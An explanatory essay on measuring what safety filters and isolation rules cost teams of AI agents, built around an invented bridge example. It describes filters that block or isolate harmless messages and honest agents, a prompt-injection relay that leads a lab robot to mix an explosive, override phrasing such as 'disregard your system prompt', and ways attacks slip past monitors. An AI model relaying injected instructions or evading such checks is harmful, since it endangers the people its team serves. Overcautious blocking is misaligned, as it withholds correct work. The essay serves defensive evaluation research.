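# Measuring what safety filters and isolation rules cost groups of AI agents

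## What filters and isolation rules do to messages between agents

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work on one task by exchanging messages. An agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps and can send messages or use tools such as a web search. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) uses a wider definition that includes agents with competing goals that influence each other only by changing a shared environment, but the safeguards below protect teams with a common task. Developers protect these teams with filters and isolation rules. A filter blocks, deletes or rewrites single messages. An isolation rule cuts an agent off from the others, temporarily or permanently, once the agent looks suspect. Both stop attacks, but they also affect harmless messages and honest agents. Their collateral damage is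 the useful work, viewpoints or correct information they destroy, counted separately from the harm they prevent.

Suppose a town asks a team of five agents whether a ten-tonne maintenance truck may cross an old bridge. The finder searches for documents, the selector picks the useful passages, the reasoner works out an answer from them, the checker looks for mistakes, and the writer drafts the reply. They exchange messages over three rounds, so the checker can ask the reasoner to revise its work and the reasoner can ask the finder for more documents. At the end, every agent states its own answer, and the writer reports the majority answer.

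The bridge is invented, but researchers build similar systems. Luo, Zheng and colleagues tested defences on five agents that discuss a question for three rounds and then vote (*Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification*, 2026). *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) describes a system with separate agents for planning the query, selecting evidence and writing the answer. A missing message does damage in that design because the writing agent works from the documents that the selecting agent chose. If the key document is missing, the writing agent falls back on what its model learned in training.

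### How one bad message spreads

Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* that one agent's failure can spread to all the others because agents forward and summarise each other's messages and store them in shared memory.

Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, staged this in a simulated chemistry laboratory with seven agents. They slipped a malicious instruction to one agent, which passed it to a colleague as an urgent customer order. The colleague passed it to the agent that managed the lab, the manager passed it to the agent that ran the lab robot, and the robot mixed an explosive. The wording changed at every step, so a filter that looked for the attacker's original text would have missed the later copies. Averaged over five models, a little under a quarter of the undefended runs ended in an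 explosion. (The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.)

Falsehoods can spread between agents without an attacker. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, followed single false statements through teams of agents. They count an agent as having adopted a falsehood when its output states it or its conclusion depends on it. In their model, each adopter has a chance β per round of convincing each agent that reads its output, and drops the falsehood at a rate δ, which covers forgetting, self-correction and outside checks. A small error grows at first if βρ > δ, where ρ rises with how densely the agents are connected. For a decentralised team, they fitted β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. If those values carried over to the bridge team, with all five agents reading each other, ρ would be 4 and βρ would be 1.48, about sixty times δ. In their runs, an average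 of 82% to 100% of agents had adopted the error by the end, depending on who read whom.

Only the dropping rate in that equation depends on the statement being false. Surprising statements travel through the same channels whether they are true or false, so a safeguard that narrows those channels slows both kinds. Xie and colleagues themselves complain that existing protections can weaken the flow of useful information.

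### From a safety instruction to permanent isolation

The mildest intervention leaves every message in place and adds a warning about suspicious messages to each agent's prompt, the standing text that tells it how to behave. Peigné and colleagues tested a passive version of this warning and an active one that also told agents to counteract the spread of such messages. Even the passive version cut agents' average compliance with harmless but unusual requests from 87% to 52%.

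A warning label is only slightly stronger. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a coding product in which one agent can hand work to another. An automated check reviews both the work handed over and the results that come back. It can refuse the handoff, but it only adds a warning to suspect results and lets them through. Checks of this kind are no longer unusual. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that auto mode would become the default on most of the company's plans.

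A filter can also rewrite messages. STAR, a defence built by Luo and colleagues, splits each message into sentences and asks a language model to label each sentence true or false, with a confidence between 0 and 1. The model also writes a replacement for each false sentence. STAR then adds up the confidences of the false sentences. If the sum passes a threshold, the other agents receive the corrected message, and the agent that sent the original loses its vote on the final answer. Because STAR adds up the confidences, an honest agent that writes long messages has more chances to pass the threshold than one that writes short messages.

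Blocking removes a message. Correction instead repairs or rewrites a suspect message, or restores a suspect agent. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) blocks hostile messages that arrive from outside the team. When somebody has tampered with a message between two honest agents, it deletes the message and has the sender write it again, which is closer to correction.

Quarantine restricts an agent rather than blocking a single message. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes something close to a temporary quarantine, although it limits what an agent may do rather than whom it may write to. Once an agent has read untrusted outside content, the software around it marks it as contaminated. The agent may still summarise, classify and extract, but high-risk actions fail or need approval. Full powers return only after a reset of the agent's working text or a clearance procedure outside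 the model, and the agent cannot clear itself. Reading untrusted content triggers these limits even if no harm has been found. The finder in the bridge team reads outside documents all day, so it would be restricted nearly all the time.

Permanent isolation, which removes an agent entirely, is the harshest step. *Who's the Mole?* (2025) compares it with talking a flagged agent back to its assigned role over several turns, which preserves whatever the agent can still contribute. Shi and colleagues argue that removal disrupts the flow of information between agents, and that the disruption is worse when the removed agent is at the centre of the network. The finder is such an agent, because no other agent has any documents without it.

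### One harmless message, three losses

In the bridge example, every agent has read an old inspection report that gives a weight limit of 12 tonnes. In the second round, the finder discovers a correction notice from the inspectorate and forwards it: "Disregard all earlier load figures for this bridge. Use 7 tonnes." The notice also includes an engineer's remark that years of light traffic have done more damage than any single heavy vehicle, so a weight limit is the wrong way to think about this bridge.

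The message is true, but it looks much like an attack because it tells agents to ignore what came before. Such orders are the stock form of prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that a model will read. A defence that learns what normal traffic looks like may also flag the message, because correction notices are rare. Shi and colleagues, for example, train their defence on attack-free runs and flag messages that push the simulated state of the team too far from the usual pattern. Suppose the filter blocks the message.

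The task then fails because the selector has only the old report, so the reasoner compares 10 with 12 and the writer tells the town that the truck may cross. Anyone who scores final answers will notice this loss.

The same block can also remove a viewpoint, and the score may not reflect the loss. If the truck weighed six tonnes, "yes" would be the right answer under either limit, and the team would get full marks. But the engineer's argument about wear would still be missing from the discussion and the reply, so the town would never learn that somebody had questioned the idea of a weight limit.

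Finally, the group can lose what the finder knows. In the ten-tonne truck example, only the finder has read the notice, and it answers "no" while the other four agents answer "yes". Researchers can call this a minority-correct answer, meaning a right answer held by fewer agents than a wrong one. The blocked message was the finder's only way to persuade the others, though they might have outvoted it anyway. In that case the final answer is wrong with or without the filter, and comparing scores shows no difference. But without the filter, the right figure would at least have been in the record of the discussion, where another agent or an engineer at the town hall could have found it.

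A filter that corrects messages can still keep the notice's content from getting through. If a verifier checks each sentence against the same old report that everyone else relies on, it would label "7 tonnes" an error and replace it with "12 tonnes". The other agents would then read the wrong figure under the finder's name, which is arguably worse than receiving no notice.

### Wrong target, or right target and too much force

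The filter in the example so far blocked a harmless message, but useful information can also be lost when a filter blocks a harmful one. Suppose an attacker has hidden an instruction in one of the documents, and the finder forwards that document together with the correction notice. The filter is right to block the message, but the 7-tonne limit is still lost.

Luo and colleagues give a real example of such a mixture. A malicious agent, asked why a heavy metal band needed electricity at a stadium, wrote two sentences that their verifier marked as correct and a third that steered the team to the wrong option. STAR repaired the third sentence and kept the other two, whereas a filter that discards whole messages would have removed all three.

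The same happens with agents. In *INFA-Guard*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) single out what they call infected agents, which are honest agents that an attacker has won over. Defenders cannot ignore them. When the researchers dealt only with the original attackers, the attack's success rate after three rounds was 11% higher for poisoned memories and 30% higher for attacks through tools than when they dealt with infected agents too. But infected agents were doing their jobs before the attack, so the researchers rewrite those agents' replies and replace only the attackers. They replace each attacker with a copy of the honest agent that looks least suspicious, including its role and memory. This keeps the network intact, but in a team like the bridge team it could replace the finder with a second checker, leaving nobody to search.

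The distinction matters for measurement because the remedies differ. Better detection reduces the losses from wrong targets, but not the loss of useful work removed along with a real attack. Even a flawless detector can therefore cause collateral damage, which a count of false alarms won't include. Some of the damage may also come from having fewer messages or agents, regardless of which ones. A random-removal baseline, a comparison run in which the experimenter removes the same number at random, helps separate that part from the effect of which ones the filter removes.

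### The four outcomes of a check

Any yes-or-no check on a message or an agent can end in four ways.

| | The item is harmful | The item is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **The check flags it** | harm caught (true positive) | false alarm (false positive) |
| **The check lets it pass** | harm missed (false negative) | correct pass (true negative) |

People report false alarms as a share of two different totals. The false-positive rate is the share of all harmless items that the check flags, which is the risk that an honest message will be flagged. The false-discovery share is the share of all flagged items that are harmless, which is how often an alarm is wrong. The two can differ widely, depending on the base rate, which is the share of all items that are harmful.

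Anthropic reports that the check in its coding product had a false-positive rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, or about 40 needless blocks, and missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions from a separate collection. Neither figure gives the false-discovery share, because neither collection shows how often dangerous actions occur in ordinary work. Some published measures leave out false positives entirely. Luo and colleagues report a "detection accuracy" above 70% for STAR, which they define as the share of malicious agents it identifies, so a rule that flagged every agent would score 100%.

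Filling in the table requires a reference standard, which is an independent judgement of whether each flagged item was harmful. Experimenters who assign the attackers themselves have this standard for agents, but not automatically for messages, because an attacker can also write true sentences. A clean run, in which no attack takes place, avoids much of this difficulty because every flag that indicates an attack is a false positive.

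### When a filter is overcautious

We can't conclude from any of these rates alone that a filter is too strict. Tightening a filter slightly blocks a few more attacks and a few more harmless messages. The filter is overcautious if losing those extra harmless messages does more damage than the extra attacks would have done. An overcautious filter can still be much better than no filter. Thirty needless blocks might be acceptable in the chemistry lab if they prevent one more explosion, while even two might be too many for a team that sorts holiday photographs.

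How much harm a false alarm does depends heavily on what happens next. When Anthropic's check blocks a harmless action, the agent receives the reason and tries another way, so the usual result is one retry. Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* says that the company tuned the model's misuse filters conservatively and that they will sometimes catch harmless requests. A different model then answers, and the user learns of the switch. A company may be right or wrong to accept false positives in order to release a powerful model sooner, but their existence does not settle which. In the bridge team, a blocked notice has no second route, so the same error rate would do far more harm.

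Researchers who tune filters rarely assign a value to the harm from a missed attack or a blocked message. Shi and colleagues set their alarm threshold at the median deviation in attack-free runs plus k times a measure of the spread, and they varied k from 1 to 6. Low values produced too many false positives, high values let attacks through, and detection was most stable between 2 and 4. They judged this by precision (the share of flags that are right), recall (the share of attacks caught) and F1, which combines the two. F1 doesn't account for the severity of either harm, so a town that risks losing one correction notice and a laboratory that risks an explosion would get the same recommended k.

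## What error rates imply before any experiment is run

Weighing lost messages against prevented attacks requires a number for the loss. An experimenter can get one by running the team on the same tasks twice with no attacker present, once without the safeguard and once with it. Collateral damage is the difference between the two expected results:

C = E[result | clean run, no intervention] − E[result | clean run, intervention]

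The expectation is an average over many runs, because language models rarely produce exactly the same output twice. The result can be the share of tasks solved, the number of distinct viewpoints in the discussion, or how often a correct answer held by a minority of agents survives to the end. For the six-tonne truck on the old bridge, C is zero if we score the final answer but positive if we score the number of distinct viewpoints.

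Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured C for defences that screen an agent's memory and encountered most of the problems that can distort the measurement. Accuracy without any defence ranged from 48.5% to 80.0% across five conversations, so Bhowmik compared answers question by question, because an unpaired comparison would have hidden an effect of a few points. Repeats of the same undefended run differed by up to 3.0 points even with the model's randomness setting at zero. Accuracy on one conversation changed by nine points under a defence that never fired. In an earlier version of the study, the defended agent had run on a different model from the undefended one, and this difference accounted for 2.9 of the 4.4 points of lost accuracy that Bhowmik had attributed to the defence.

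### The comparison under attack

When a filter removes a real attack, it can remove useful work along with it. Clean runs can't measure this loss because they contain no attacks. Attacked runs are needed, but comparing success rates with and without the filter can still hide the loss. Suppose a team under attack solves 60% of its tasks without a filter and 70% with one. The ten-point gain is a net effect, so we can't tell from it whether the filter also removed useful work.

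It is better to compare the filter with an ideal defence, which removes all the harmful content and nothing else, even when a message mixes harmful and useful sentences. If the team would solve 82% of its tasks under that defence, the real filter falls 12 points short. To find out how much of the shortfall comes from missed attacks, the experimenter can do another run that deletes only the harmful content the real filter caught. If the team solves 78% in that run, missed attacks account for four points of the shortfall and collateral damage for eight. The visible gain of ten points is the 22 points of possible benefit minus these two losses.

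Experimenters can build the ideal defence because they planted the attacks themselves. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, replayed identical tool calls in a clean and a poisoned environment and labelled every output that differed as injected. The ideal defence would delete exactly that difference. It has to do so where the planted text enters, because honest agents soon mix that text into their own messages.

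When an attack only adds text, removing exactly that text restores the clean run, so an ideal defence should score about as well as the undefended team does without an attack. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) adds that a defence should not be so strict that it lowers the agent's original score on clean runs. When an attacker takes over an agent, removing that agent leaves the team one member short, so even an ideal defence may score below the clean run.

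*Kairos* (2026) shows why a defence should be compared with clean runs as well as with an undefended agent under attack. The defence it describes raised the share of tasks solved under attack from 59.8% to 69.5%, but the undefended agent solved 82.7% in clean runs. If an ideal defence would roughly match that clean score, this one fell 13 points short. Only 2.7% of attacks succeeded with the defence in place, so I doubt successful attacks explain much of the gap, although an attack can distract an agent without succeeding.

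On a second benchmark with more open-ended tasks, the same defence barely changed the clean score (51.7% against 53.3%), but the share of tasks solved under attack fell from 55.5% to 37.1%, a loss that would not have shown up in clean runs alone.

Attack success is even less informative on its own. *CT0* (2026) describes tests in which one guard cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but also cut completed clean tasks from 23 to 13 out of 32. With another guard, 2 attacks succeeded and 22 clean tasks were completed. The two guards would seem nearly equal if judged only by attacks.

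### Why most flagged messages can be harmless

Suppose 1% of 10,000 messages are harmful, and a filter flags 90% of harmful messages and 5% of harmless ones. The filter catches 90 of the 100 harmful messages but also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. About 85% of the 585 flagged messages are therefore harmless.

In general, with base rate π, detection rate d and false-positive rate f, the false-discovery share is

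(1 − π)f / [(1 − π)f + πd]

The false-discovery share depends mostly on the base rate. One of Liu's test sets contains 585 harmless and 432 poisoned tool outputs, and on that mixture the same filter would have a false-discovery share of about 7%. A developer who relied on that benchmark figure would underestimate the share when deploying the filter on the 10,000 messages.

The classic source for this problem in computer security is Axelsson's 1999 paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. A journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, followed in 2000. Axelsson imagined a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records, which gives a base rate of 2 in 100,000. If a detector caught every intrusion and had a false-positive rate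 of 1 in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. Lowering the detection rate to 70% would reduce that share only to 58%, but raising the false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000, with every intrusion still caught, would reduce it to about 2%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, rather than missed intrusions, limit what such a detector can do, but acknowledged that the base rate was an assumption.

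In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for thousands of phrases typical of prompt injection. The phrases turned up on 20,350 pages, and manual checks confirmed instructions aimed at an AI on 9,676 of them. The other pages were false alarms, about nine per million addresses searched. That is slightly below the rate Axelsson asked for, yet more than half of the flagged pages were false alarms. Many of the confirmed instructions were not attacks, since site owners also use such instructions to protect their content or to identify bots.

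In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) found about one attack per 3.3 million items on GitHub. At that rate, a filter with Axelsson's false-positive rate would raise about 33 false alarms for every attack. They counted only text hidden from human readers, so they will have missed some attacks, and traffic inside an agent team may be quite different. When they ran a keyword search on a month of GitHub text, 116 of the 123 remaining matches were false positives. Of these false positives, 29 were security reports and discussions that quoted attacks, which is a nuisance for any team of agents that works on security.

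If only 0.1% of the 10,000 messages were harmful, the filter would still flag about 500 harmless ones, but it would catch nine attacks instead of 90. It would therefore flag about 55 harmless messages for each attack it caught, instead of 5.5.

Those averages can hide an overcautious setting. Suppose a looser version of the filter catches 80% of harmful messages and flags 1% of harmless ones. With the original base rate, it catches 80 attacks and loses 99 harmless messages. The strict version catches ten more attacks but loses 396 more harmless messages, or about 40 for each extra attack caught. The strict setting is overcautious if losing those 40 messages harms the team more than letting one attack through.

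### How small error rates add up

An isolation rule gives a single filter error a lasting effect. If a filter flags each harmless message with probability f, and the flags are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n messages is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Suppose five honest agents send 20 messages each and f = 1%. A rule that isolates an agent after one flag has an 18% chance of isolating any given agent, and it will isolate at least one of the five in 63% of such runs.

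Requiring two flags before isolation cuts the chance of isolating at least one honest agent from 63% to about 8%. However, a malicious agent can keep sending messages after its first flag, and one that needs only a single message to do its damage never reaches the limit. The protection also weakens as flags accumulate. If each agent sends 100 messages and flags never expire, the chance of isolating at least one honest agent rises to 78%.

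Liu's data provide a check on the formula. Liu ran detectors over 339 harmless tool outputs from 97 tasks, about 3.5 per task, and counted a task as stopped by a detector if it flagged any of the task's outputs. The middle column below gives the formula's result for a task with the average number of outputs.

| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks stopped, by the formula | Tasks stopped, observed |
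|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 71% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 71% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 74% | 53.6% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3% | 3.1% |

The formula gives an upper estimate here, partly because some tasks have more outputs than others. That can't explain the difference between ProtectAI v2 and Prompt Guard 1, which were run on the same tasks. Prompt Guard 1 flagged slightly more outputs but stopped far fewer tasks, so its false alarms must be concentrated in fewer tasks. Bhowmik's memory filter shows the same pattern. It judged ten memories per question and dropped 2.2% of them. Independent drops would have affected 20% of questions, but the actual figure was 14.9%.

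Clustering leaves the average number of false alarms unchanged but concentrates them on fewer runs or fewer agents. This can make a single-flag rule less damaging than the formula suggests, but it undermines the two-flag rule. Suppose the bridge team's finder, who constantly forwards odd documents, has a false-positive rate of 5% and the other four agents have none, so only the finder is ever wrongly isolated. The average rate is still 1%. A single-flag rule now isolates the finder in 64% of clean runs, about the same as before. The two-flag rule isolates the finder in 26%, more than three times the 8% calculated by assuming independence.

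### What a missing voter costs

Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem is the standard starting point for working out how much a team loses when an honest agent disappears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* gives the modern version. A group chooses between two options by majority vote, and each voter is right with the same probability p above one half, independently of the others. The majority then becomes more reliable as the group grows from one odd size to the next, and its chance of being right approaches certainty.

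If each agent is independently right with probability p = 70%, a majority vote of five agents is right 83.7% of the time, and a vote of three is right 78.4% of the time. Removing two of the five voters therefore lowers accuracy by 5.3 percentage points. Removing only one lowers it by the same amount if a coin toss breaks ties among the remaining four.

Combining this with the isolation rates gives a prediction of C, assuming that isolated agents lose their vote and the others vote as they would have anyway. In clean runs of 20 messages per agent with f = 1%, the single-flag rule would lower the team's accuracy from 83.7% to about 80.0%, and the two-flag rule would lower it by about 0.4 points. A loss of 3.7 points is easy to miss, since Bhowmik's confidence intervals extended between 2.4 and 4.6 points to either side. Bhowmik therefore took the absence of a detectable loss as a limit of resolution,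 not as proof that there was no loss.

The weakest assumption here is that the agents err independently. Agents that never communicate can still make the same mistakes because they rely on the same evidence, and they often share an underlying model. If all five agents rely on one source for half of the questions, they give the same answer to each of those questions, and that answer is right 70% of the time. If they are independent on the other half, five agents reach 76.8% accuracy overall and three reach 74.2%. The gap between them is then 2.6 points, compared with 5.3 under full independence. If the agents always relied on one source in this way, five would be no more accurate than one.

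According to *Odds Law* (2026), the vote share of n voters whose errors have correlation γ varies as much as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)γ) independent voters. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes a panel of nine language models equivalent to about two independent voters, which by this formula implies a correlation of about 0.44. At that correlation, five agents are equivalent to 1.8 independent voters and three to 1.6, so removing two of the five at random would lose very little. Agents also share errors in debates, so this small estimate is probably closer to practice than Condorcet's.

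But isolation rules don't remove agents at random. In the bridge team, a rule that flags unusual behaviour will tend to isolate the finder, the only agent with independent evidence, rather than the four that share the old report. The voting model doesn't capture the loss of the finder's evidence, because its voters never talk and so can't persuade each other.

The theorem's conclusion also reverses when p falls below one half, as it may on questions with misleading evidence. If each agent is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote of five independent agents is right 31.7% of the time, and a vote of three is right 35.2% of the time. A benchmark full of trick questions could therefore make an isolation rule look useful even if it removed honest agents at random.

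### Honest outliers in fault-tolerant learning

Computer scientists have studied the problem of honest but unusual participants most precisely in federated learning, where a central server trains one model using data that stays with many separate workers. Each worker sends the server a gradient, a list of numbers describing how the model should change to fit that worker's data better. Some workers may be faulty or malicious and send arbitrary numbers; these are called Byzantine workers. To limit their influence, many servers replace the average of the gradients with a rule that favours values near the middle, such as a median.

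Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, showed that such rules can fail with no attacker present. In their simplest example, workers hold either +1 or −1 in nearly equal numbers. The true average is about 0, but the middle-seeking rules return +1 or −1, so they discard about half of the honest workers' information. They also trained a model to recognise handwritten digits with 20 honest workers, using data in which some digits were much rarer than others. When the workers had different data, plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, while three protective rules reached between 80.4% and 89.9%. The models trained with the protective rules had learned the two or three most common digits and ignored the rest. When all workers had the same mix of data, the protective rules did nearly as well as averaging.

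A fourth rule, centred clipping, lost nothing in the same test. It shortens a gradient that lies far from the centre but still counts it. This is a modest argument for filters that correct outliers rather than remove them. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020), by the same three researchers, had already described permanently removing suspected workers as high-risk.

Some loss is unavoidable once attackers are present. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that for any training algorithm there is a set of workers on which the model's expected excess loss is at least of order δζ²/μ. Here δ is the largest fraction of workers that may be Byzantine, ζ² bounds how much honest workers' gradients differ from their average, and μ describes how steeply the loss rises from its minimum. The theorem assumes smooth, strongly convex loss functions, which are roughly bowl-shaped with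 a single lowest point. More data or longer training doesn't help, because the server cannot distinguish an attacker's gradient from an unusual one sent by an honest worker with rare data.

The bound is zero when δ is zero, so the losses in the attacker-free digit experiment were avoidable, as centred clipping showed. The bound also describes the worst case. If the model is flexible enough to fit every honest worker's data at once, honest gradients converge during training and attackers stand out. The researchers proved that training can then reach the optimum if attackers are few enough. By analogy, agents that disagree about a fact may converge once they share the evidence, but agents with different viewpoints may never converge, and a filter that relies on eventual agreement would keep treating the minority as suspect.

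Attackers can exploit differences between honest workers without sending anything false. In the mimic attack described by Karimireddy and colleagues, malicious workers copy one honest worker, which makes workers unlike that one look more extreme. With 5 mimics among 25 workers holding different data, accuracy under one protective rule, Krum, fell to 37%, against 93% for plain averaging. The researchers proposed bucketing, which averages small random groups of gradients before applying the protective rule, and it raised Krum's accuracy under this attack to 53%. But one attacker contaminates its whole group, so bucketing raises the share of bad inputs. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) lists this reduced tolerance for attackers among the drawbacks of bucketing, and notes that the common rules typically require similar data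 across workers.

None of these theorems covers agents that exchange text. The closest match to their setting is a filter that judges messages by how unusual they are, because it has much the same information as the server. A filter that can look up the correction notice on the inspectorate's website has a way, unavailable to the server, to tell the honest outlier from the attacker.

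## Tests of filters on harmless messages

The simplest way to test how a filter treats honest outliers is to give it only harmless texts, so that every flag is a false positive. This test requires no attacks, agents or task. However, the result depends heavily on which texts the experimenter picks, and a filter that never flags anything gets a perfect score. Researchers therefore usually pair this test with a separate one on attacks.

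### Filters that learn the word

Li and Liu (2024) introduced the test for prompt-injection filters in *InjecGuard*, where they built NotInject, a set of harmless sentences containing words that attackers favour. To find these words, they ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of ordinary requests, and kept those that ranked much higher among the attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise then removed the irrelevant ones. A language model wrote 113 harmless sentences with one of these words, 113 with two and 113 with three, and people checked them.

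Four openly available filters each wrongly flagged more than 40% of the 339 harmless sentences. Two other filters, LakeraGuard and Llama Guard 3, flagged far fewer but were weaker at catching attacks.

Li and Liu attribute false alarms to a shortcut that filters can take in training. A filter learns from examples labelled as attacks or as harmless. If "ignore" is common in the attacks and rare elsewhere, the filter can classify many examples correctly from that word alone, without learning anything about the writer's intent. One of the four filters flagged a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning in some code. Its attention weights, which show how strongly a model draws on each word, were concentrated on "ignore".

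Attention weights are only loose evidence of what causes a verdict. Li and Liu tested their own filter, InjecGuard, more directly by feeding it every entry in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word can't be an attack, so every flag meant the filter had learned a shortcut and was reacting to the word itself. They then had a language model write 1,000 harmless sentences around the flagged entries, and retrained the filter with them. InjecGuard's accuracy averaged more than 83% across attacks, ordinary requests and NotInject, well ahead of the other open filters.

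That result probably makes InjecGuard look better than it is, because the same language model wrote both the retraining and the test sentences, following the same instructions. Li, Liu and two colleagues published a later version of the work as PIGuard. In Liu's 2026 test, PIGuard still flagged 29.5% of harmless tool outputs.

In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested eight filters on NotInject and counted false positives by the number of trigger words in each sentence. Granite had the most, flagging 2 of the 113 sentences with one trigger word (1.77%), 6 of the 113 with two (5.31%) and 12 of the 113 with three (10.62%). Five other filters each flagged at most one sentence with one trigger word and between one and four with three. ShieldGemma and the researchers' own LLaDA-Guard flagged none.

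These rates are far below the 40% of 2024, but they don't show that injection filters have lost the shortcut. The eight filters look for harmful content in general, such as violence or hate speech, so they were less likely to learn to treat "ignore" as suspicious, but they have other shortcuts. Lek and colleagues also tested harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard flagged 23% of these, compared with less than 3% of the NotInject sentences, even with three trigger words. The largest version of ShieldGemma flagged only 2%, but a filter that rarely flags anything will do well on any test that contains only harmless texts. On sets that mixed harmful and harmless texts, ShieldGemma's average F1 was about 36%, while the best filters reached about 85%.

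The test is also small, so a filter could score zero and still have a false-positive rate high enough to matter. A filter with a true false-positive rate of almost 0.9% on such sentences would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of the 339. At that rate, the single-flag isolation rule would cut off at least one honest agent in nearly six out of ten clean runs of the bridge team.

### Invented and collected prompts

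A language model wrote every sentence in NotInject on request. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) compared invented prompts (single requests to a model) with prompts that people had collected for other purposes.

The test used 872 harmless prompts from three public collections. About three quarters came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large set of real conversations with chatbots. These prompts were chosen for their subject, such as security, instructions or the behaviour of models, and not because a filter had flagged them. The test also used 600 prompts written for it, in eight groups of 75 that included security lessons, analyses of attacks, role-play and technical documentation.

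To check that the prompts were harmless, two people independently labelled a sample of 200. They agreed on 199, and the first labeller judged three not clearly harmless. Including such prompts can only raise the measured false-positive rate, and there are too few of them to explain the results below.

Shire and Kim trained three filters on the same data: a simple model based on word frequencies, and two small language models, DistilBERT and DeBERTa. They trained each five times and averaged the results. They then retrained the two language models with 419 additional harmless prompts, written to resemble attacks. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that each filter flagged.

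| Filter | Ordinary prompts | Collected prompts | Invented prompts | Collected, after extra training | Invented, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 5.1% | 46.2% | 33.2% | not tried | not tried |
| DistilBERT | 2.5% | 46.1% | 48.4% | 39.0% | 1.2% |
| DeBERTa | 1.2% | 31.4% | 48.1% | 31.0% | 0.1% |

DeBERTa flagged almost a third of the collected prompts about security and related subjects, although it had an F1 of nearly 99% on the usual test and few false positives on ordinary prompts. The ranking of the filters also depended on the prompts, with the word-frequency model doing best on the invented ones and worst on the collected ones.

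Strict settings alone do not explain the filters' false positives. A filter of this kind gives each text a score between 0 and 1 and flags it above some threshold. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) warns that comparing filters at their default thresholds mostly measures the choice of threshold, and recommends choosing it to meet a stated limit on false positives. Shire and Kim tried the whole range of thresholds. None gave any of their three filters both an F1 of at least 95% and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on the collected prompts. DeBERTa's lowest false-positive rate at that F1 was 22.6%. In the training run they examined, DeBERTa gave 32% of the harmless test prompts a score of at least 0.9 and 63% a score of at most 0.1, so very few were borderline cases that a small change in the threshold could correct.

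The extra training almost eliminated false positives on the invented prompts, which resembled the new training examples, but barely changed DeBERTa's rate on the collected ones. DistilBERT's rate on the collected prompts fell by seven points, but the change varied too much between training runs to be statistically significant. Using more of the 419 prompts made no consistent difference. A developer who tested only on invented prompts would conclude that the extra training had solved the problem, while users with real questions about security would notice little improvement. Shire and Kim didn't try extra training on collected prompts, which may work better.

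Phrasing accounts for part of the difficulty with collected prompts. DeBERTa flagged 59% of those containing phrases such as "act as a" or "imagine you are", and 25% of the rest. The source of the prompts had a smaller, separate effect. DeBERTa flagged 37% of the prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, 18% from OpenAssistant and 5% from Dolly-15K. The filter's training data included paraphrased prompts from OpenAssistant and Dolly-15K, though not the test prompts themselves, so familiarity may explain some of the gap.

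The shortcut can be seen directly in the word-frequency model, because each word has a visible weight. "Disregard", "instructions", "directives" and "hidden" all made the model more likely to classify a message as an attack. It gave a 72% probability of attack to a request to explain why the phrase "disregard your system prompt" is risky. Such a filter would probably flag the bridge team's correction notice, which starts with "Disregard all earlier load figures". An even cruder filter, a fixed list of suspicious phrases, caught only 3.5% of the attacks in the ordinary test set but flagged 22.9% of the harmless prompts about security and related topics.

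Format also affects what filters flag, which is a particular concern for agents because they often exchange structured data. Shire and Kim took harmless prompts from the same set and wrapped them in JSON (a common format for tool outputs), placed them inside other text or put an official-looking instruction in front. DeBERTa flagged 81% of the altered prompts, and DeBERTa-PI, a ready-made injection filter, flagged all of them. Subject matter also affected some filters. The word-frequency model flagged a quarter of harmless legal texts but no medical ones.

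Shire and Kim stress that these rates come from deliberately difficult material and are not estimates of how a filter would perform in ordinary use. DeBERTa might produce very few false positives for a team that mostly exchanges holiday plans and a great many for one that reviews security reports.

### Honest agents that reason differently

PIDS-Bench tests single prompts in English, so even its wrapped versions only approximate messages between agents. In *BlindGuard*, Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a detector on actual messages between agents and analysed its mistakes. BlindGuard turns each agent's reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and combines it with information about the agent's neighbours and the whole team. Like the middle-seeking rules in federated learning, it then scores each agent by its distance from the rest of the group, without access to the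 truth.

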